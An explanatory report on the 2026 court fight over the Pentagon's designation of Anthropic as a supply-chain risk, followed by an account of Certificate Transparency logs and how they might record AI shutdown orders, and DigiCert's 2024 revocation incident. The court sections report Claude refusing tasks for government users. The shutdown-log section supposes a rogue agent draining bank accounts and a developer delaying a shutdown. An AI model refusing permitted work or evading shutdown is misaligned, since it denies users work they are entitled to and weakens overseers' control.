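Courts decide how much process is due, and when, using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how far additional procedure would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost and delay of additional procedure. The courts in Anthropic's case disagreed about all three.

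**The private interest.** Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit's April refusal of a stay, which described Anthropic's stake as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The D.C. Circuit was then deciding on interim relief, not applying *Mathews*, and it was reviewing a smaller measure, since the president's ban and Hegseth's bar on contractors were part of the California case. Even so, the same three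 judges decided the case in September.

In his memo, Michael warned mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it, and that each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it. The government did not dispute this evidence. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off the model during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had been able to respond in court, he dropped that claim in his next declaration and discussed only the risk from updates. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake if the Pentagon had asked before acting.

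The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the designation on grounds that do not depend on remote control. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. If those were the real grounds for the designation, a prior hearing about remote access would have changed little.

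Judge Lin considered similar incidents and thought they were much weaker evidence. The refusals she examined came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. The question about the operation came from one unnamed Anthropic executive speaking to a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A company can supply details like these that an agency may not know, which is a reason to hear from the company early. But they do not fully answer the majority's concern, since a commander may reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses, even if nobody intended the refusal.

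Both courts accepted that national security can justify acting before the affected party has a chance to respond. Judge Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move if warned. She found no comparable reason in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could keep a suspect update off its systems while Anthropic prepared a reply. Secrecy was not an obstacle either, because the government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

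The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need for speed allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. In April the court had stressed that it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

One can test a claim of urgency by asking what would have gone wrong during a short notice period, such as two weeks. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it did not fear immediate sabotage. It could answer that replacing a model across military networks takes time, and that the urgent task was to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems during a war. But a temporary halt to new installations would have achieved that, and the Pentagon could then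 have heard Anthropic before deciding on a permanent exclusion.

### Retaliation

Judge Lin found that the government had used a power meant for removing unsafe suppliers to punish a critic. Under her test for retaliation, the company must first show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can then still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing without that motive.

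Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Other conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same technology, Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was soon discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with the company.

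The timing also counted against the Pentagon, because Michael finished the risk analysis one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Regulations assign that analysis to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation. Even if that was so, the same official was bargaining with a company and assessing whether it was a threat. Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any.

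The government's best argument was that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth tied the threat of designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential term and not for supporting more regulation of AI. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in that court, criticizes the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand of a supplier it relies on for critical missions.

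Judge Lin answered that the dispute was already public when Hegseth made the threat, and that nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before then. She also inferred from a government filing that accepting the term would not have spared the company, because the Pentagon now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. This inference is weaker, since Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted the term. The refusal and the criticism came so close together that timing alone cannot show which one the Pentagon was reacting to. Michael's memo is better evidence, because it cites the criticism as a reason. The breadth of the measures also suggests punishment, at least for the ban on unrelated business.

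### The dissent and the meaning of "supply chain risk"

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. According to Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that her two colleagues focused on AI's unpredictability. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

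The definition covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate its use. On a narrow reading, "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it and covers only hostile tampering. That excludes a supplier that openly states its limits and offers to help its customer switch, as Anthropic did. On a wide reading, "manipulate" needs no hostile motive and could cover a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, since this training shapes how the model functions.

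Under the wide reading, almost any developer could qualify as a risk once it disagreed with the Pentagon, because every developer trains some refusals into its models. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what can get them excluded.

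### Where the rulings conflict

The courts differed partly because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", while section 4713 requires only a risk from "any person". Judge Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. A court could therefore uphold one designation and strike down the other without contradicting itself. Judge Lin found procedural faults in the report to Congress and the choice of risk assessor, but these concern only section 3252. She also ruled on the president's ban and the bar on contractors' unrelated business, neither of which the D.C. Circuit had to review.

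The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found no urgency that excused the lack of a prior hearing, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that a later hearing was enough. Hegseth made both designations of Anthropic on the same day, after the same dispute, and the company learned of both on 4 March. The Fifth Amendment does not change with the statute an agency uses. Section 4713 has an express exception for urgent cases, but a statute cannot lower the constitutional minimum, and Judge Lin held that complying with section 3252 would not have been enough either.

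The courts also disagree about motive. Judge Lin found that criticism drove the Pentagon's actions, while the majority found that a contract term did. Judge Lin found retaliation in the formal section 3252 designation as well as in the public ban, and Hegseth signed that designation on the same day as the one under section 4713. This makes the findings hard to reconcile by treating the section 4713 designation as a security measure and only the public ban as punishment.

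Neither court can overrule the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts under section 4713. Judge Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the section 3252 designation cancelled and to a permanent injunction against most of the agencies it had sued. She left the agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, so even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude.

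### Whether a failed later hearing makes the error harmless

The D.C. Circuit majority had a second reason for rejecting Anthropic's complaint about notice. It said that even if the Pentagon should have given notice earlier, the error was harmless, meaning it made no difference to the outcome. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had received the determination on 19 March and the Pentagon still refused to change its mind on 3 June.

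This reasoning has some force, because courts try not to order an agency to repeat a procedure that will end in the same decision. By June the Pentagon had Anthropic's evidence, and the government had already stopped relying on its claim about remote control, yet it kept the designation. The comparison with Hesai also supports the majority. Hesai won its case, but its label stayed in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, and Anthropic had arguably already received much the same reconsideration.

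But the June refusal is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. An official who holds a hearing before acting can still decide whether to act and how far to go without admitting a mistake. By June, Hegseth would have had to admit one after publicly calling the decision final and after the government had defended it in two courts for three months. The refusal came fifteen days after oral argument in the D.C. Circuit and one day before both sides' supplemental briefs were due. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon reconsidered in bad faith, but withdrawing the designation at that point would have been much harder for it than choosing a milder measure at the start.

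An earlier hearing might also have changed the decision without reversing it. If Michael had known that Anthropic could not reach an installed model, he would have had to base his memo on updates and refusals. Closer testing of each new version would have been an obvious way to address the concern about updates, and an ordinary end to the contract might have dealt with the refusals. Hegseth could still have rejected both options, but he would have had to explain why, and Congress could have checked his reasons.

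The majority's approach also gives agencies an incentive to skip hearings. If an agency's later refusal to reconsider can prove that the missing hearing was harmless, the agency can use its own refusal as an excuse. Judge Lin avoided this problem when the government made a similar argument about section 3252's procedures. She treated an error as harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision, and held that Hegseth's commitment to his course did not rule out his changing his mind with fuller information. She quoted *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit said that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have had no effect. The trial court in that case had called any violation harmless because Hesai had not shown that the violation harmed it.

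Under a better test, a court would consider what the company would have said at a prior hearing, and whether a reasonable official who had not yet committed to a result could have decided differently. An agency could still show that an error was harmless, for example if the company had nothing new to offer. Anthropic did have something new to offer, and the government changed its argument soon after hearing it.

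### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Judge Lin's ruling. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

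Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear this one. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the petition was still pending and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

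## Certificate Transparency and what a public log can prove

The public had to piece together the two US actions against Anthropic from company statements, leaked letters and court filings. Website certificates have a much better public record. Under Certificate Transparency, which three Google engineers designed after a security breach in 2011, logs that anyone can read hold almost every certificate the main browsers will accept. Some of the assurances these logs provide rest on mathematics, and others rest on trust in the companies that run them. Anyone designing a similar log for shutdown decisions needs to distinguish between the two.

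### From DigiNotar to public logs

A web certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name, such as a bank's web address, to a cryptographic key. The bank's server uses the key to prove to a visitor's browser that it is the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts.

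Almost any authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless or hacked authority endangers every site. In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. With such a certificate, an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can impersonate the real site without setting off a browser warning. Site owners had no complete list of issued certificates to check for false ones.

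*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed a way to log certificates publicly. Educated Guesswork's blog post *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* describes the basic idea in three steps: a certificate authority publishes every certificate it issues, domain owners check the published certificates for any they did not request, and browsers reject unpublished certificates. Without the last step, browsers could accept a false certificate that a dishonest authority had given to an attacker and not published.

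### How a log proves what it contains

The logs rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to a text without revealing it. An agency could make a sealed entry by publishing the hash of its reasons today. Anyone who received the reasons later could hash them and compare the two hashes. The agency should first add a long random string to the text, because outsiders could otherwise hash likely wordings until one matched.

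A log combines the hashes of its entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. In the eight-entry example below, each single letter stands for the hash of one entry, and each group of letters stands for the hash of the two items beneath it.

```
                 ABCDEFGH (root)
               /                 \
           ABCD                   EFGH
          /    \                 /    \
        AB      CD             EF      GH
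       /  \    /  \           /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D         E    F  G    H
```

The root depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree without requiring anyone to download the rest. To prove the third entry, the log supplies three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. Someone who has the entry can then do the following:

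1. Hash the entry to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH and compare the result with the published root.

If the two match, the entry is in the tree. To pass off a different third entry, a forger would have to find one that led to the same root, which nobody can feasibly do. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, the proof is less than a kilobyte.

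The log regularly signs a statement, called a signed tree head, that gives its latest root, the number of entries and the time. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log had six entries, so that its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries and supplies the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The reader hashes ABCD with EF and checks that the result matches the old root. The reader then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, hashes ABCD with EFGH, and checks that the result matches the new root. If both checks succeed, nobody has altered or removed the first six entries. Even for a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

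### Why logging does not hold up certificates

In the simplest design, an authority would wait for the log to publish a new tree before issuing a certificate. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* calculates that with one new tree a day, a site would wait twelve hours on average. Authorities normally issue certificates in seconds, and a site whose certificate has expired is effectively offline until it gets a new one.

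The designers avoided this wait by having the log immediately return a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, when an authority submits a certificate. The receipt is a signed promise to publish the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* says is usually 24 hours. The authority puts the receipt inside the certificate, so the site's owner doesn't have to do anything.

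The authority cannot finish the certificate until it has submitted it to the log, so it first submits a precertificate, which contains the same details plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Laurie and colleagues treat issuing a false precertificate as seriously as issuing a false certificate, so an authority cannot excuse a false precertificate as a draft.

Logging is also quick because the log checks a certificate's signatures but not whether the applicant owns the domain. The signatures must lead back to an authority the log accepts, which keeps out spam and identifies who is responsible. A log would have accepted DigiNotar's false certificate for Google, and Google could then have found it there.

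Log failures can stop certificates from being issued, because an authority that cannot get enough receipts from the logs cannot issue a usable certificate. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, calls this bottleneck "terrifying" but notes that it had not yet caused a global outage.

### What makes authorities use the logs

Browsers enforce logging by refusing certificates that lack receipts. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that if a site's certificate doesn't meet these requirements, Chrome blocks the connection and shows the user a full-page warning. Issuing an unlogged certificate doesn't break Chrome's rules, but the certificate won't work in Chrome, so the authority's customers have a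 strong reason to want it logged.

This rule has an exception for copies of Chrome whose list of approved logs is out of date. Google publishes a new list every day, and a copy that has not received one for 70 days stops requiring receipts. Otherwise it would gradually lose access to the web as new logs replaced the ones on its list.

A case from 2025 shows the risk of not enforcing logging. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests. Most programs that use this kind of service do not check for receipts, so some could have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Fina did log them, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates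 for 1.1.1.1* (2025) calls their discovery "a lucky one".

### Logs need readers

A log makes a false certificate visible, but it does not stop an authority from issuing one or a browser from accepting it. Someone still has to notice the entry and get the certificate revoked. Monitors download the new entries and alert domain owners to suspicious ones.

Monitoring certificate logs can work very well. SSLMate, which runs a monitor, recounts how Google's monitor found an unauthorised certificate for google.com in the logs in 2015. The certificate came from Symantec, then a major certificate authority, which had issued more than a hundred test certificates for 76 domains without the owners' permission. Google first made Symantec log everything it issued. After further misconduct came to light, all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

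Cloudflare's experience with Fina was less reassuring. Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitor that warns customers about false certificates, yet for 18 months it missed false certificates for its own service. A smaller company would probably have done worse. Cloudflare's monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named a numerical address. The company had also not switched on alerts for all its domains, because its filters would have let through too many for staff to read. When outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private reports before acting on a public one.

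### Split views and witnesses

The proofs described so far apply to only one tree. A dishonest log operator could keep two trees and show them to different people, which is called a split view. The operator could show a browser a tree containing a false certificate for a bank and show the bank a tree without it, and every proof that either of them checked would be valid.

Two parties who are shown different versions of a log can expose the deception by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the log operator cheated, because only the operator could have signed them. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to exchange tree heads, which they called gossip, and left the details to a later document. Browsers have no natural way to find and talk to one another, and according to Educated Guesswork, no browser ever implemented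 gossip. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is more cautious than the first version of the standard and acknowledges that a log operator can get around the audits by showing inconsistent views, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Receipts weaken the system further, because a receipt is only a promise to publish the certificate. A certificate authority and two log operators could conspire to issue a false certificate with valid receipts and never publish it. Educated Guesswork therefore argues that the deployed system works more like a countersignature than a publicly verifiable record.

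The same post describes a partial remedy, in which Chrome takes receipts from a small share of users' connections and checks whether Google has seen the certificates in the logs. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that Chrome retired two logs run by the company DigiCert in April 2025 because its audits kept finding certificates with valid receipts that the logs had not included. Many certificates were missing because the logs had technical trouble, but an attacker who used one false certificate against a few people might escape a check based on samples. The public also has to rely on Google to carry out the check.

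Witnesses offer a stronger defence. A witness keeps the last tree head it saw, asks the log for a consistency proof, and countersigns the new head only if the proof shows that entries have been added and none changed or removed. This takes little work because the witness does not need to read the entries. Suppose there are five witnesses and a reader accepts a tree head only with four of their signatures. To maintain two conflicting trees, the log's operator would need four signatures on each, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. In general, with *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, a split view needs at least 2*q* − *n* dishonest witnesses. Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder, but it also makes it more likely that a few offline witnesses will prevent readers from accepting new tree heads.

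Browser makers are now planning certificates that build in this check. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order, so that an authority certifies a site by adding it to a log. Outside cosigners check that the log has only grown, and the finished certificate contains their signatures and an inclusion proof, which shows the browser that the certificate has been logged rather than promising that it will be. The main motive is to keep certificates small, since signatures that can resist quantum computers are many times longer than today's and the new format needs fewer of them.

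Google plans for the first public certificates of this kind to be issued in early 2027, according to *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, aims to have its own system ready for production that year and has secured more than €1 million for the work (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple has also committed to the format and requires three cosignatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

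### When the log itself fails

Far more logs have failed by accident than through any known conspiracy. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. In six of those, the log had issued receipts for certificates it never published.

In 2021 a log called Yeti 2022 was ended by one flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The log then signed a tree head covering more than 65 million entries, including the wrong hash. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that the operator could not repair the log, because changing the entry to fit the wrong hash was computationally impossible and signing a corrected root would have looked exactly like cheating. No website was affected, because certificates carry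 receipts from several logs and browsers still count some receipts from retired logs.

Browser makers make little allowance for honest mistakes by log operators. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome treats nearly every log incident as equivalent to intentional misbehaviour. This is harsh on operators, but it means Chrome doesn't have to work out their motives. The approach is only practical because other logs can take over. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also lets Chrome remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

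Many failures happen because logs issue receipts before they publish the entries. In September 2025, two more DigiCert logs kept issuing receipts while most attempts to read their entries failed. Ayer (2025) warned in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage* that tens of millions of receipts covered certificates that monitors could not see. He recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. He estimates that this change, simpler storage, and safeguards against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

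A newer design, the static log, already works much like this. It holds each submission briefly, adds a batch of entries to the tree, and only then returns the receipts. Chrome allows these logs a maximum merge delay of one minute instead of the usual day. They are also much cheaper because they store their data as plain files instead of in a database. Let's Encrypt's older logs cost almost a million dollars a year in cloud services (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), whereas Ristić reports that the first static log costs about $10,000. The first figure covers several very large logs, so the comparison is rough. But a log of government shutdown orders would have a tiny fraction of the entries, so cost would hardly be an obstacle. Finding several independent organisations to run and watch it would be harder. Although the whole web depends on certificate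 logs, only five organisations run the ones that hold most of the world's certificates.

### What a log could prove about a shutdown

The second version of the standard notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as someone sets rules for what may enter. A log of shutdown decisions could accept any order signed by a recognised agency, company or registry. As with a certificate log, acceptance would not depend on whether the order was justified. This would keep the log fast and give its operator little power over the outcome, but an entry would not imply approval.

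Such a log could show that a particular text existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Hegseth, for example, announced the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic before his department had written down its formal reasons. If the law had required the Pentagon to log a sealed copy of its reasons with the announcement, outsiders would have seen on the first day that no such entry existed. A sealed copy logged when Hegseth signed the designation would have let Anthropic check that the text it received more than two weeks later was the same one. A log entry could not have shown whether the stated reasons were true or were the Pentagon's real reasons.

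A shutdown log would also need different rules on correction and storage. An agency that named the wrong model could not edit its entry and would have to add a correction that refers to it. Merkle Tree Certificates allow logs to discard entries for certificates that expired long ago, since no browser needs them. A shutdown log would have to keep old entries because a developer or researcher may want to examine a shutdown years later.

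### Logging withdrawals instead of grants

A certificate log records grants. Certificate holders want browsers to accept their certificates, so they have a reason to present the log's receipt. A shutdown withdraws a permission, and the party that loses it has no reason to present proof of the loss.

If an AI agent that books rooms shows a hotel a receipt for its registration, the hotel can verify that a registry once registered the agent, but not whether the registry has since revoked the registration. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but this kind of tree has no equally short proof that an entry is absent. To rule out a revocation, the hotel would have to read every entry up to the latest tree head, or rely on someone who had. It would also need to know that the tree head was recent, because an attacker could hide a new revocation by supplying yesterday's tree head.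 Certificate Transparency does not solve this problem. Browsers learn about revoked certificates mainly through separate lists, and certificate authorities follow revocation deadlines that are also separate from Certificate Transparency.

One way around this is to make permissions expire quickly. Ivezic reports that Apple's new policy includes a seven-day validity rule for certificates. If an agent's credential also lasted only a week, a registry could shut the agent out by declining to renew the credential, and hotels would not need to check for revocations. But a log of grants would not record that decision. The agent's entries would stop, just as they would if its owner had lost interest. For accountability, the registry would also need to log refusals to renew.

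Logging withdrawals is easier in one respect, because a developer usually notices when its model goes offline, whereas a bank has no way of knowing about a false certificate unless someone finds it in a log. The developer is therefore a natural monitor, and it needs the log mainly to prove what the decision-maker decided and when.

### Whether to obey an order that is not in the log

A browser rejects a certificate that lacks a receipt from a log. The same rule for shutdowns would let a developer, cloud host or store ignore any order without a receipt. Decision-makers would then have to log every order they wanted anyone to obey, making the log as complete as certificate logs. In normal conditions the delay would be small, since a static log can publish an entry within a minute. Sealed entries could protect sensitive reasons.

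When logging fails, a browser may wrongly refuse a certificate and keep someone from reaching a website, which is annoying but usually safe, whereas a cloud host that refuses a shutdown order because its receipt is missing leaves a dangerous system running. Five of the 23 log failures that Ayer counts were outages lasting several days. Using several logs would make a complete failure unlikely, but an attacker whose agent was emptying bank accounts would have a good reason to attack all of them at once. A log operator could also keep a system running by withholding a receipt, a power that nobody intended to give it. A developer could try to delay a shutdown by disputing whether the receipt was valid.

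A private logging rule could not protect a company that refused a government order. Anthropic could not have answered Lutnick's threat of penalties by pointing out that the order had no log receipt. Only a statute could make logging a condition of a valid order, and legislators would be reluctant to let a technical fault suspend an emergency power.

If recipients have to obey unlogged orders, urgent shutdowns can go ahead when the logs are down, but nothing forces a decision-maker to log. An agency could record its routine decisions and leave out the embarrassing ones, much as a dishonest certificate authority could if browsers did not check that certificates were logged. The resulting record might be worse than none, because it would look complete. Suppose an agency logged 90 sound orders and left out ten bad ones. Anyone using the log to estimate the agency's error rate would get zero,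 and no proof about the tree would reveal the missing orders.

Recipients of shutdown orders could fill some of these gaps. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, since the authority's signature shows where it came from. If agencies signed their shutdown orders digitally, recipients could submit them the same way. Anthropic could then have logged Lutnick's letter on the evening it arrived, four days before Bloomberg published it, if the law allowed it to disclose the text. But a developer may prefer to stay quiet while it negotiates, or may be required to keep the order secret. And when the government only makes an informal request, there is no order to submit.

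A workable rule probably lies between the two. Recipients would obey at once, and the decision-maker would face a penalty if no entry appeared by a deadline. Chrome does something similar when it immediately accepts a log's promise to add an entry and retires logs that break their promises. Chrome can retire a log by changing a list it controls, but only a legislature or a court could impose a comparable penalty on a government department.

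## Urgent certificate revocation and the court order that delayed it

A certificate authority that learns of a faulty certificate must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, and browser makers can stop trusting an authority that is often late. In July 2024, a customer of DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, persuaded a US court to block a revocation a few hours before it was due. DigiCert then missed the deadline for every other affected customer too.

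### Who set the deadlines

The deadlines come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and companies whose software relies on certificates. Browser makers require every authority they trust, including non-members, to follow the Forum's rules. The present split between 24 hours and five days dates from a 2018 ballot (CA/Browser Forum, 2018). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed the ballot, and a DigiCert employee endorsed it.

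An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate if an outsider has obtained its secret key, or if evidence shows that the authority's check on who controls the domain was unreliable. DigiCert (2020) lists eleven less urgent grounds with a five-day limit, such as misuse of a certificate or inaccurate information in it. Because the limit depends on the type of fault, the authority doesn't have to judge how dangerous a particular case is before acting. But this means the 24-hour limit applies equally to a flaw in a domain check that nobody has exploited and to a key stolen from a bank.

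Revocation is also permanent. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) bars authorities from suspending a certificate, and from removing a revocation before the certificate would have expired. The authority can still issue a replacement, which customers with automated systems can install quickly. A mistaken revocation therefore does little harm to customers who have prepared for one, but most of the customers in DigiCert's case had not.

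### A missing underscore

To check that an applicant controls a domain, DigiCert sometimes gives them a long random string. The applicant creates a subdomain named with that string and points it to DigiCert. Once DigiCert finds the subdomain, it issues the certificate. The Forum's rules require the subdomain's name to start with an underscore. From August 2019 until June 2024, part of DigiCert's system neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

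DigiCert (2024) told customers that the underscore stops the random string from matching a real subdomain by chance, and that the odds of a match were "practically negligible". A commenter on Mozilla's public bug tracker objected that, more importantly, the underscore protects services that let the public create subdomains under a shared domain but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user of such a service might have created the subdomain DigiCert was looking for and obtained a certificate for the whole shared domain, including other people's sites.

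Jeremy Rowley, who led DigiCert's compliance team, published a detailed timeline on the tracker and resigned over the incident. Rowley writes in *DigiCert* that a researcher began asking about the random strings on 3 July. Staff repeatedly asked for the serial number of an affected certificate, and the company did not review the code until 27 July. A software update in June had already fixed the flaw by accident.

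DigiCert reported the problem publicly at 02:17 UTC on 29 July. It then spent about twenty hours identifying 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, and at 22:36 gave them 24 hours' notice. Critics on the tracker argued that the 24 hours should start when an authority learns of a fault, even if it has not yet identified the certificates. If the 24 hours had started with the public report, customers would have had less than four hours' notice. DigiCert could process all the revocations in about an hour and a half, so nearly all the time pressure fell on customers, who had to install the replacements.

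### The restraining order

On 30 July, Alegeus Technologies, which runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah. It also asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. The court granted it about an hour later, according to a statement from DigiCert's lawyers in a second thread on the tracker, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024). The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates of 72 Alegeus websites for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

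A lawyer's presentation, the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), sets out how Alegeus argued each part of the usual four-part test:

- **Irreparable harm:** people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.
- **Likely success in the lawsuit:** DigiCert had promised valid certificates and had broken the contract by checking the domains improperly.
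- **Balance of hardship:** waiting would not hurt DigiCert, whose own mistake had caused the problem.
- **Public interest:** revocation would harm millions of consumers, whereas a week's delay would do little damage.

The judge heard none of the replies. Under the Forum's rules, customers must accept that an authority may revoke a certificate immediately when the rules require it. Alegeus gave the court its main contract, which did not mention this, but left out the terms of use that DigiCert says were part of the contract. Alegeus did tell the court about the 24-hour rule but, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out, wrongly described it as a bylaw of a club that DigiCert had chosen to join. Nobody represented website visitors, whom the deadline is meant to protect.

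### The deadline slips for everyone

DigiCert had been refusing every request for more time. Less than an hour after the court's order, it decided to allow delays until 3 August. It told customers in a status notice that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services (DigiCert, 2024).

The company meant to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but about 500 requests arrived once people heard that a delay was possible. It had not kept track of the reasons customers gave in earlier requests because it was rejecting all of those requests. Staff could not separate real emergencies from poor planning, so on 1 August they stopped trying and let every customer that had not finished replacing its old certificates keep them until 3 August.

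DigiCert revoked the last of the 83,267 certificates that day. It had helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order. The court did so on 3 August. No court decided whether Alegeus had a right to the delay.

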